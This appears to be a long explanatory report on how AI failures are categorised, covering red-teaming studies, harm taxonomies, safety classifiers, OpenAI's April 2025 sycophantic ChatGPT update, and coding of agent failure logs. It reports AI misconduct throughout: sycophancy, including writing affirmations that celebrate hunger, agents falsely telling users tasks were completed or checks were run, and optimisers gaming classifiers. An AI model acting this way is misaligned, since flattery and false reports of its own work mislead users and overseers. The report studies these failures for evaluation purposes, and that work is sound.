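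The reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Ganguli and colleagues measured this with Fleiss's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. Leaving out the attacker raised the success-or-failure figure to 0.55. These figures measure agreement about success rather than about the choice of tag, but they suggest that people would also disagree about which replies belong in a record of failures.

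The researchers identified two gaps left by the open brief. Nobody asked the chatbot for harmful computer code, although its training data had included code. Anthropic staff who tested the models informally also found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data, including one that relied on role-play.

Without a list, the crowdworkers had to think of each harm themselves, just as people given a pruned fault tree for a car had to think of the missing causes. Many crowdworkers probably did not know that the chatbot could write code. Ganguli and colleagues could have mentioned code in the instructions but kept them loose to encourage creativity, and they said it was unclear how to strike the right balance. They suggested combining a taxonomy with open exploration.

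### Defining the failure after reading the outputs

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, proposed that a red team should read a model's outputs before deciding what to search for. They argued that a team that already has a classifier for a failure can use it to filter the model's training data or outputs, so searching for the failure adds little. Red teaming is more useful when nobody can yet say exactly what the failure looks like.

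Their method has three steps. In the explore step, the team samples many outputs, groups similar ones and draws some from every group, so that the most common kinds don't crowd out the rest. In the establish step, people choose labels for these outputs and apply them, and the team trains a classifier on the labeled outputs. In the exploit step, the team trains another model to write prompts whose replies the classifier will mark as failures. The team also rewards this model for variety. In a trial without that reward, it wrote the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples.

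Casper and colleagues used the method to make GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, produce false statements. They sampled 20,000 sentences and had two people label each one as true or false based on common knowledge. While exploring, they noticed that many sentences were opinions or were too vague or obscure to judge, so they added a third label, "neither".

In the finished dataset, CommonClaim, 60% of the sentences counted as true, 22% as false and 18% as neither. The two annotators agreed on only 60.5% of sentences. Most disagreements were about whether a sentence belonged in the new "neither" category. For 27.7% of sentences, one annotator chose "neither" and the other did not, while for 11.7% one chose true and the other false.

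For comparison, the researchers ran the same search with a classifier trained on CREAK, an existing dataset of claims labelled only true or false.

| | CREAK classifier | CommonClaim classifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's sampled sentences marked false | 61% | 30% |
| Replies marked false after the search | 95% | 74% |
| What the replies contained | Toxic and violent text that made no true or false claim | Political claims, many on subjects common in misinformation |

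The CREAK classifier had no label for text that makes no claim, so it had to call such text either true or false. The prompt-writer learned to produce text that the classifier wrongly labelled false. The classifier marked 95% of the replies false, and a team that looked only at the scores would have preferred it. An annotator who misfiles a failure distorts a count, but here the search was optimising for the mistake, so almost the entire output was misclassified text.

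The experiment doesn't show that the extra label alone made the difference. Casper and colleagues also trained a classifier on the same 20,000 sentences with the same three labels, but assigned by ChatGPT. The search using that classifier failed in much the same way as the one using CREAK, so human judgement seems to have mattered as well as the list. Even the successful classifier recognised only 19% of "neither" sentences in a test. The researchers judged the final replies by reading examples, not by counting how many were false.

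Casper and colleagues also knew from the start that they were looking for falsehoods. They asked GPT-3 for interesting facts and filtered out the sentences that looked least like factual claims, which would have removed many other kinds of failure before anyone read them. They acknowledge that they did not test a case where the user has no prior idea of the failure, and leave that to future work. Their results support revising a definition after seeing the data, which is a smaller achievement than finding a failure that no one had named.

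### What a detailed list adds

Open exploration tends to produce many examples of a few obvious harms. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, tried to correct this with a top-down list. They started with eight broad categories, such as privacy and misinformation, and used GPT-4 to help divide them into 71 areas, 274 groups and 2,255 specific topics. A language model then generated roughly 128,000 test questions from the list. The program tracked which topics already had questions and favoured the neglected ones.

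Zhang and colleagues compared their self-harm questions with those in BeaverTails, an existing dataset whose prompts were collected before they were categorised. BeaverTails had 148 prompts about self-harm. Most were about a few behaviours such as suicide, and almost none covered emotional forms of self-harm, such as extreme isolation or constant self-criticism. Zhang and colleagues used their new list to generate about 10,000 self-harm questions, spread evenly over dozens of topics.

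Part of this advantage comes from size, since 148 prompts could not cover so many topics in any depth. Zhang and colleagues also measured both sets against their own list, which was bound to favour the set they had generated from it. Still, the basic claim is convincing. The program will write questions about any topic on the list, even one that would rarely occur to a human attacker.

Under the same procedure, adding detail to the listed areas doesn't help find failures outside them. If an airline tests its chatbot with 10,000 questions about self-harm, it may learn that the chatbot responds well to someone who mentions suicide but badly to someone who describes extreme loneliness. It won't learn that the chatbot promises refunds the airline doesn't offer. Dividing self-harm into twice as many topics would make the test more thorough, but it would still have no questions about refunds. The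 scoring has a similar limit. Zhang and colleagues gave their judge model separate criteria for each broad category, so a reply to a self-harm question could contain a different sort of failure and still score well.

A red team can get a perfect coverage score without finding any harm outside the categories it was given. According to *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), an automated red team should discover new failures, but the coverage score for the paper's system counts how many of six preset threat categories its attacks reach. The system also has a novelty score, which compares its prompts with known attacks, but a new attack can easily lead to a known harm.

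### Red teams that add to the list

Microsoft's red team sees defining new harms as part of its job. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but they measure "preexisting notions of harm". When a model gains a new ability, the red team has to work out what could go wrong, and its findings can become a new benchmark.

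For example, the team noticed that newer models might be better at persuading people, and asked how a criminal could use this. It connected a model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, and showed that the combination could hold a spoken conversation designed to defraud someone. Checking written replies for offensive language would not have revealed this.

In another project, the team played users in distress, such as someone who had lost a loved one. These users were not attacking the chatbot, and a reply could harm them without looking offensive. The team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that describe relevant scenarios and possible effects on the user, with examples of acceptable and risky replies. Once other testers can use these guidelines, the harm will in effect be on a list of things to test for, rather than left to open exploration.

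Bullwinkel and colleagues base their argument on experience with over 100 products rather than on a count of the new harms each method found. They still use automation. Their own software generates and scores attacks on a large scale, but a person first has to give it an objective. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a model trained to attack other models, similarly notes that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that the model did not consider.

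Even the wording of the objective matters. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran an experiment that varied only the instructions. They took instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's, and rewrote them to name a broad area of harm, a narrower part of it, or one specific harm. A language model followed each version to attack five models, including itself. A judge model decided which attacks had succeeded.

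| Area of harm | Broad area named | Narrower area named | One specific harm named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (such as impersonation) | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

In two of the three areas, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific. One reason may be that models are especially likely to refuse when a prompt names a notorious danger. Attacks also succeeded less often when the instructions explicitly defined harm (15.1%, against 18.7% without a definition), but this comparison used only five original texts, which differed in other ways too.

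The experiment measured how often attacks worked, not how many kinds of harm they revealed, and the attackers were all language models. It therefore does not show whether loose instructions uncover more unlisted failures than strict ones. The results do support Feffer and colleagues' more modest conclusion that the instructions partly determine what a red team finds, and that a company publishing a success rate should therefore also describe them. Finding few harms in an area that the instructions never mentioned is very weak evidence that the model is safe there.

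### Comparing listed harms with real ones

Reports of harm in actual use offer an independent check on these lists. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 public reports of AI failures and kept the 68 for which they could find most or all of the conversation. They grouped these into ten categories derived from the cases themselves.

More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation or fabrication, which most lists of AI harms already include. About another tenth fell under "interaction disconnect", where the chatbot lost track of the conversation, for instance by saying goodbye to a customer who still had questions. This failure does not clearly fit any of Zhang and colleagues' eight categories, which they designed around users with improper intentions. Le Jeune and colleagues attributed only 15% of the incidents to deliberate abuse and 76% to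 flaws in the model. A red team that only imitates attackers could therefore miss much of what goes wrong for ordinary users.

The sample is small and far from representative. It leaves out failures that companies kept private, and Le Jeune and colleagues selected incidents that could damage the company running the chatbot. That selection probably explains why reputational damage was the main harm in almost 90% of the incidents.

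Top-down lists did better in a larger study. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined 499 incidents from two public databases. They combined two earlier taxonomies and revised the combined version as they read the incidents. The final version had 41 harms in 12 categories, and only one of those harms was missing from the literature they had reviewed.

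Li and colleagues called the new harm "overburdening ecosystems" and applied it to 26 incidents, about 5% of the total. In several cases, magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that their editors could not keep up and stopped accepting submissions online. Red teaming a chatbot one reply at a time would be unlikely to reveal this, because each story could be harmless on its own and the damage came from the number of them. It also affected people who had never used the chatbot.

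The single addition suggests that the earlier lists covered most of the harms that reach the public databases. But the researchers began with those lists, so they may have fitted some unfamiliar incidents into familiar categories. They also recorded only the two most severe harms per incident, which would have hidden some minor ones. The databases record single events, so a harm that builds up over years, such as a gradual loss of human creativity, is unlikely to appear. Sensational cases like deepfakes are probably overrepresented.

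The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues found that someone had usually listed a harm before. But a particular company's list can still omit a harm that is well known elsewhere, and the software meant to catch a listed harm can still miss it.

### What it costs to add a harm to a safety classifier

Many companies run a safety classifier, also called a guardrail, that checks a chatbot's conversations for harmful content. Suppose the airline's classifier has labels for hate, violence and self-harm, and the airline now wants it to catch unauthorised promises of refunds. If the classifier has fixed labels, the airline must define the new harm, collect and label examples, retrain the classifier, and check that it still detects the old harms. Examples of a newly noticed harm may be hard to find. *RealHarm* drew on more than 700 reports but produced only 68 conversations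 for ten categories.

A newer kind of classifier reads a written policy each time it runs, so the airline could add a paragraph about refunds and start testing it the same day. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) lists among related work, classify content this way. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail whose operators can define new risk categories while it is in use. *SingGuard* (2026) presents another, with more than 80 detailed risk types built in. Its operators can narrow or expand these, or write their own rules.

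Le Jeune and colleagues tested something close to this choice. They ran ten moderation systems on their 68 harmful conversations and on 68 corrected versions in which the chatbot behaved properly. They also gave three general-purpose language models written descriptions of the ten *RealHarm* categories and asked them to do the same job. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Harmful conversations caught (of 68) | Corrected conversations wrongly flagged (of 68) |
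|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| LlamaGuard with PromptGuard | 29 | 12 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with written categories | 51 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with written categories | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, with written categories | 61 | 5 |

The general-purpose models did much better overall. LLM Guard caught about as many harmful conversations as Gemini, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Some of the moderation systems had no label for misinformation or bad customer service, so many of their misses were failures outside their categories.

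The general-purpose models differed in more than their written categories, though. They were larger and more expensive to run, and they could read the whole conversation, which several of the moderation systems could not. Their categories also came from the same incidents that the test used, so the test covered harms that somebody had already noticed and described well. A fairer comparison would test the same model twice, first with one category removed from its policy and then with it restored, and count how many failures in that category it caught each time.

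There is still little research on how well guardrails handle unfamiliar policies. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that LlavaGuard, an image classifier trained on several versions of a policy, still could not recognise harmful categories outside its original list. It also reports a serious shortage of tests with policies that differ from the training data. In one experiment, *UniGuard* (2026) added written policies to the training of a small guardrail model. The model's score rose from 64.78 to 70.26 on a test with policies from the same area, but barely changed on two other tests. Training on some policies evidently did not enable the model to apply new ones in general.

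A classifier can also appear to apply a policy while relying on what it learned in training. *LPG* (2026) describes a way to check for this by changing the rules so that content that was unsafe becomes safe. A classifier that relies on its training will still call the content unsafe. The airline would need to check the opposite change, from safe to unsafe, because a promise of a refund looks harmless until a rule forbids it.

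Long policies also make classification harder, because the classifier has to find the few rules that apply. The examples in DynaBench, one of the tests that *LPG* uses, come with about 14 rules on average and as many as 91. Adding a rule takes little effort, but it gives the classifier more text to process and more rules it could confuse. Having a rule for a risk also doesn't guarantee that a guardrail will detect it well. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that guardrails varied widely in how well they detected different risks, even though every category came from a platform's official safety policy.

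Someone still has to notice the harm before writing the rule. The airline could try to avoid this with a general instruction to flag anything else that might hurt a customer, but that would be as vague as the question about "potentially harmful" answers that OpenAI dropped. Once the airline has a specific rule, it can run the classifier again on any old conversations it has kept. It would then have figures for the new category from earlier months, which a hospital cannot get by adding a box to its reporting form.

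## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. Researchers call this sycophancy and had measured it in chatbots for years, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for it. The company's two accounts suggest that the failure came from the ratings used to train the model, and that some of the checks relied on similar ratings.

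### The release and the rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

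Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. In one case, which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update introduced a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".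 The company gave no figures for how much each change contributed, so the thumbs signal is a likely but unproven cause.

### What the release checks covered

OpenAI ran four kinds of check on the update.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's guidelines | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
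| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide | Did not block the release |
| A/B test with a small group of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI also uses red teaming, but only for its most advanced models and risky new products, so it probably did not red-team an update it expected to be fairly subtle.

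Sycophancy was not listed in these checks, although OpenAI explicitly discourages it in the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and others were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on a chatbot. None of this work was part of the release process yet, and nobody had asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy. Some testers were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style.

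Another reason the A/B test was a weak safeguard is that it measured the update partly by thumbs ratings, which the company had just started using as an extra training signal. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings will produce a more flattering model, and a test that uses the same kind of rating will then show an improvement.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good A/B test results and the testers' unease. It released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision may have looked better at the time, since testers might feel that something is slightly off about many harmless updates. OpenAI did not report how often this happens. The doubts were also hard to act on because the testers had neither named the problem nor measured it. If OpenAI had asked them to mark sycophantic replies, managers might have had a count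 to compare with earlier versions.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. It also planned an early-testing phase for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. The sycophancy tests cover only the kind of failure that had just occurred. Letting testers' doubts block a release could also prevent failures that nobody has listed, although it would probably delay some harmless updates.

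### What researchers already knew about sycophancy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used "sycophancy" to mean seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four tasks and found sycophancy in all five. One task tested whether an assistant's feedback changed when the user claimed to have written a poem or to dislike an argument. In another, the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 then wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The other two tested whether an assistant would adopt a wrong answer that the user hinted at, and whether it would analyse a famous poem without correcting the user's mistake about who wrote it.

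Later work links at least one form of sycophancy to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 openly available model versions from different stages of training. Versions without this assistant training rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, while every version with it showed the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues found some sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings are not the only cause.

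OpenAI could have run these tests before April 2025, but they might not have caught everything. The 2023 tasks dealt with facts, arguments, mathematics and poems, and none involved a user who was angry or about to make a rash decision. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) counts five main ways of measuring sycophancy and criticises the field for not checking whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. A company can therefore test for sycophancy and still miss the kind its users encounter.

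Splitting the category might not help annotators much. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations where a model was under social pressure. A classifier that saw only the text told the modes apart 57.8% of the time, whereas the model's internal activity separated them perfectly. Annotators choosing among three labels after reading the replies would probably make many mistakes, even though the modes arise in different ways and might need different remedies.

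### How an average score can favour flattery

Training can encourage a failure that annotators never chose. In a made-up example, a user asks a chatbot about a plan to leave a steady job and sell candles. Annotators give two answers scores out of 10 for helpfulness and accuracy, and the company trains on the average. The plain answer points out that the plan has no budget. The flattering one calls the plan inspired and mentions the missing budget only in passing.

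| | Plain answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 7 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 8 | 7 |
| Average | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Average with a one-point penalty for flattery | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| The same penalty, if annotators notice flattery 40% of the time | 7.5 | 7.6 |

Without a penalty, the flattering answer scores half a point higher, so training makes answers like it more common. This can happen when annotators find a warm answer more helpful and value that more than the lost accuracy, even if none of them prefers flattery as such.

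A one-point penalty for flattery reverses the order only if annotators apply it often enough. If they notice flattery in 40% of the answers that contain it, the average penalty is 0.4 points and the flattering answer still scores higher. The plain answer scores higher on average only if they notice flattery more than half the time.

The company could also limit flattery without a category for it, by giving accuracy more weight. If helpfulness makes up a quarter of the score, the plain answer gets 7.75 and the flattering one 7.5. If helpfulness makes up more than a third, the flattering answer scores higher. This resembles OpenAI's explanation of the April update, in which a new signal diluted an older one that had been limiting sycophancy. This protection is fragile because if someone changes the weights for an unrelated reason, there is no flattery score to show the effect.

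An omitted quality matters most when it is correlated with a quality that annotators do rate. An unlisted failure in the medical rubric had a weight of zero, but flattery in the candle example is worse. It adds two points for helpfulness and subtracts one for accuracy, so its effective weight is positive. But if annotators rate British and American spelling equally, leaving spelling off the form will not push the model towards either. People who design a rating form could therefore look for omissions by asking what would raise an answer's score without making the answer better.

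Sharma and colleagues found this sort of correlation in real ratings. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had used for training and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 qualities, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how well each quality predicted which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although the ratings also favoured truthful answers. No single quality changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about six percentage points. A preference this small can still affect a model, because training reinforces it over a very large number of answers.

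The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher in 45% of cases. Each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so these figures show how often a heavily optimised answer can win, not how often an ordinary one would.

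### What ratings miss and what they contain

The candle example assumed that annotators rated accuracy correctly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether they do. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts, most of them written by language models, for ten types of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests. A different group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Six of the ten error types affected the overall scores. Refusal had the largest effect, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request had much smaller ones. The other four types showed no effect, but each appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the study could hardly have detected one.

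In a second experiment, the researchers instructed models to answer in different styles and compared the crowdworkers' labels with their own more careful ones.

| Style of answer | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in assertive answers, while the crowdworkers found the fewest in them. A missing category cannot explain the gap, because the form had a box for factual errors and the instructions told people to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the researchers labelled only about 60 answers in each style and knew what they were testing, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to dismiss. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality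 scores, so training could also increase assertiveness without anybody asking for it.

Hosking et al. and Sharma et al. decided in advance which qualities to measure. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) tried to discover them from the ratings instead. Their program converts each answer in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that finds recurring patterns, describes the difference using 32 features, of which about four are active in any one pair. A language model looks at examples of each feature and names it, such as "uses emojis". The researchers then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

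They applied this to seven datasets and found that the hidden preferences differed a great deal. In Community Alignment, a dataset about values, optimistic answers that left out criticism were preferred 12 percentage points more often, while Reddit users favoured answers that took a critical stance. In Anthropic's data, annotators marked answers down by 14 points for expressing uncertainty. A company that mixes such datasets could be training its model towards flattery with one and away from it with another.

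The most worrying preference came from LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots. Its users disliked refusals so strongly that refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, and they often chose a toxic reply instead. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on these ratings, and it picked the safe answer only 8.9% of the time on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. When they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed the preference most strongly, the score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss in other abilities. This required no new ratings, so the repair is easy once somebody has spotted the preference and judged it harmful.

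The method's 32 features captured about two thirds of what an ordinary reward model could learn from the ratings, leaving the other third undescribed. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because the numbers that represent a text's meaning are unlikely to show whether it is true. The method would therefore probably miss the crowdworkers' trust in confident mistakes.

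### Whether overall ratings make categories unnecessary

One argument for simply asking people which answer they prefer is that an annotator who dislikes flattery can mark it down whether or not the form has a box for it. The same goes for any other failure the form's designers did not foresee. Some evidence supports this view. Hosking and colleagues concluded that overall scores covered a fairly wide range of errors. They also found that people who had first gone through the list of errors gave overall scores that depended more on those errors, so a list can narrow an annotator's judgement. OpenAI's expert testers, who also had no box for sycophancy, came closest to noticing the problem before the release.

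An overall rating can penalise a failure only if the rater notices and dislikes it. Crowdworkers overlooked most of the factual errors in assertive answers. Flattery is even harder to penalise, because a person may notice it and enjoy it. The rating also comes too early to reflect some kinds of harm. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan may regret it a year later. OpenAI blamed the April update on its focus on short-term feedback.

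The answers in a pair also have to differ, because an annotator cannot express even a strong dislike of flattery if both answers flatter the user equally. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. A company can check which preferences a dataset can measure before it pays for ratings, by looking at how the answers in each pair differ.

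Like a catch-all category, an overall rating collects reactions to failures that nobody listed, but not the reasons for them. A user who thinks the chatbot is fawning and one who got a wrong date press the same thumbs-down button. To find out that flattery is increasing, somebody has to ask users for reasons or read the conversations, and then create a category for flattery to compare the next version with this one.

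### Sycophancy tests in 2026

OpenAI did test its next main model, GPT-5, for sycophancy. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site Wizwand, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 and 4 for two versions of GPT-5 (lower scores mean less sycophancy). Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* reports that in early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

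Sycophancy was less prominent a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is the system card, or safety report, for the models that ChatGPT began using in August 2026. It has sections on disallowed content, mental health, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health and hallucinations, but none on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy without publishing the results. The closest published test is for emotional reliance and uses long conversations between simulated users and the model. GPT-5.6 Sol followed OpenAI's policy in 96.1% of its replies, compared with 98.9% for the previous model, a difference that OpenAI did not consider significant. A reply that praised a hopeless business plan could pass this test, because such praise doesn't necessarily make the user dependent on the chatbot.

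OpenAI also measures factual errors in conversations that users flagged as wrong. This measure draws on real failures, but it depends on users noticing them, and a user whose mistaken idea ChatGPT has just praised is unlikely to flag the response.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance. It also includes tests of whether a model deceives users about its own work, for example by claiming to have run a check it skipped. In coding tasks at the highest reasoning setting, Sol deceived users in this way four times as often as Astra. Such deception is a different failure from agreeing with a user who is wrong, and progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other.

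Anthropic does report on sycophancy by name. Its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. The candle example suggests how a penalty for flattery could encourage such responses. Suppose the candle plan is sound. An encouraging and honest answer rated 9 for helpfulness and 8 for accuracy would average 8.5, but would drop to 7.5 if annotators mistook the encouragement for flattery. An answer that listed only the risks, rated 8 on both, would then win with an average of 8. A sycophancy test therefore needs good plans as well as bad ones, so that a model cannot pass by discouraging everyone.

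## Building failure categories from the logs of AI agents

OpenAI's testers knew only that ChatGPT's April update felt slightly off. Researchers who study AI agents, which are language models that use software to carry out tasks, have more evidence because an agent leaves a log of the steps it takes. They usually collect runs they already know failed, then work out what kind of failure each one was. Several recent studies do this by bottom-up coding, and some use language models for most of the work.

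### Coding three logs by hand

Suppose a company's office agent fails at tasks for three users: totaling March's invoices in a spreadsheet, getting a train ticket to Leeds, and emailing a report to a client. An annotator reads each log and writes a note on it before any list of categories exists.

| Log | Free-text note | Category, added later |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Worked out the total and told the user it had finished, but never created the spreadsheet | Omitted final action |
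| Train | Found a suitable train, wrote that it would now book it, then stopped | Omitted final action |
| Email | Tried to send the report, got an error from the mail server, told the user the client had it | Ignored error |

The annotator then groups the notes. The invoice and train logs belong together because the agent never attempted the action that would have given the user a result, and a check before the agent stops could prevent both failures. In the email log the agent did attempt the action, so it needs to respond to error messages instead. The categories depend partly on what the annotator hopes to correct. Somebody studying honesty might reasonably put the invoice and email logs together, because in both the agent told the user something false.

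Each group needs a definition that another person could apply. For example, "omitted final action" might mean that the agent prepares a result but never attempts the step that would deliver it. A failed attempt would not belong in this group.

To test the definitions, two people independently label 20 new failed runs, and they agree on 16, or 80%. If each person uses each of the two labels ten times, they would agree on about half the runs by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a two-person measure related to the one Ganguli and colleagues used for red-team attacks, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so here it is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

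Suppose the four disagreements are all about runs where an error interrupted the agent and it gave up before the final step. Both definitions fit these runs, so the annotators agree to count them as ignored errors. They add that rule to the definitions, relabel the earlier logs and test again on new ones. If they then find a run where the agent emailed the wrong client, neither definition fits, so they need another category.

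### Criteria that change during grading

The annotators in this example changed a definition after seeing more logs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that experienced developers do the same even on a simple task. They gave nine people who had built products with language models up to 40 minutes to work with GPT-3.5 Turbo's outputs for one prompt. The model was instructed to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets, and to leave out hashtags. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, has the user mark some outputs good or bad, and looks for automatic checks that match those marks.

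The participants needed criteria to mark the outputs, but the marking led them to change those criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and they saw two forms of it in the same five participants, who wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people, for example, first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns.

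Participants could also share a criterion but disagree about what it meant. All of them had a rule against hashtags. One thought "#Nike" in a tweet should produce no entity at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol, so it suited only the participant who wanted "Nike".

Adding a criterion for a newly noticed failure clearly improves coverage, but reinterpreting an existing one is harder to judge. The two people who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to a common mistake. Keeping the old rule also has a drawback, since one participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks.

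Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully determine the criteria until they have judged some outputs. A study of nine people in one short session can't establish that for every task, and most of them had little time to revise their criteria. But the result is evidence against writing a rubric in advance and treating it as finished, as with the medical rubrics that rewarded completeness and barely addressed padding. A developer could read a sample of outputs before writing the rubric (one participant suggested at least 20) and regrade the earlier ones after changing it. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria permanently, because a new model or prompt brings new kinds of output.

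### A list for teams of agents

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy from 2025, is the standard list of failures for systems in which several agents work together. According to *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026), it distils 14 failure modes from hundreds of annotated runs. Its three groups cover faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. The modes include repeating a step, failing to ask for clarification and ignoring another agent's input. Three annotators independently labelled 15 runs and reached a kappa of 0.88, which indicates very high agreement. MAST's developers did not claim that it covered every failure.

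Other researchers soon found failures that MAST does not cover. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) lists 65 types of failure, drawn from 397 failures in the research literature and 1,196 that programmers had discussed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. About 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST, such as an agent sending a valid request to an outside service that has changed or gone offline. The researchers also checked 50 of the GitHub failures one by one and judged that MAST could not describe 39 of them (78%).

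Li and colleagues included single agents and faults in the surrounding infrastructure, so these percentages don't mean that MAST misses most failures of the systems it was designed for. They also note that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents. The percentages do show that high agreement between annotators, here a kappa of 0.88, is little evidence that a list will cover the failures of a different kind of system.

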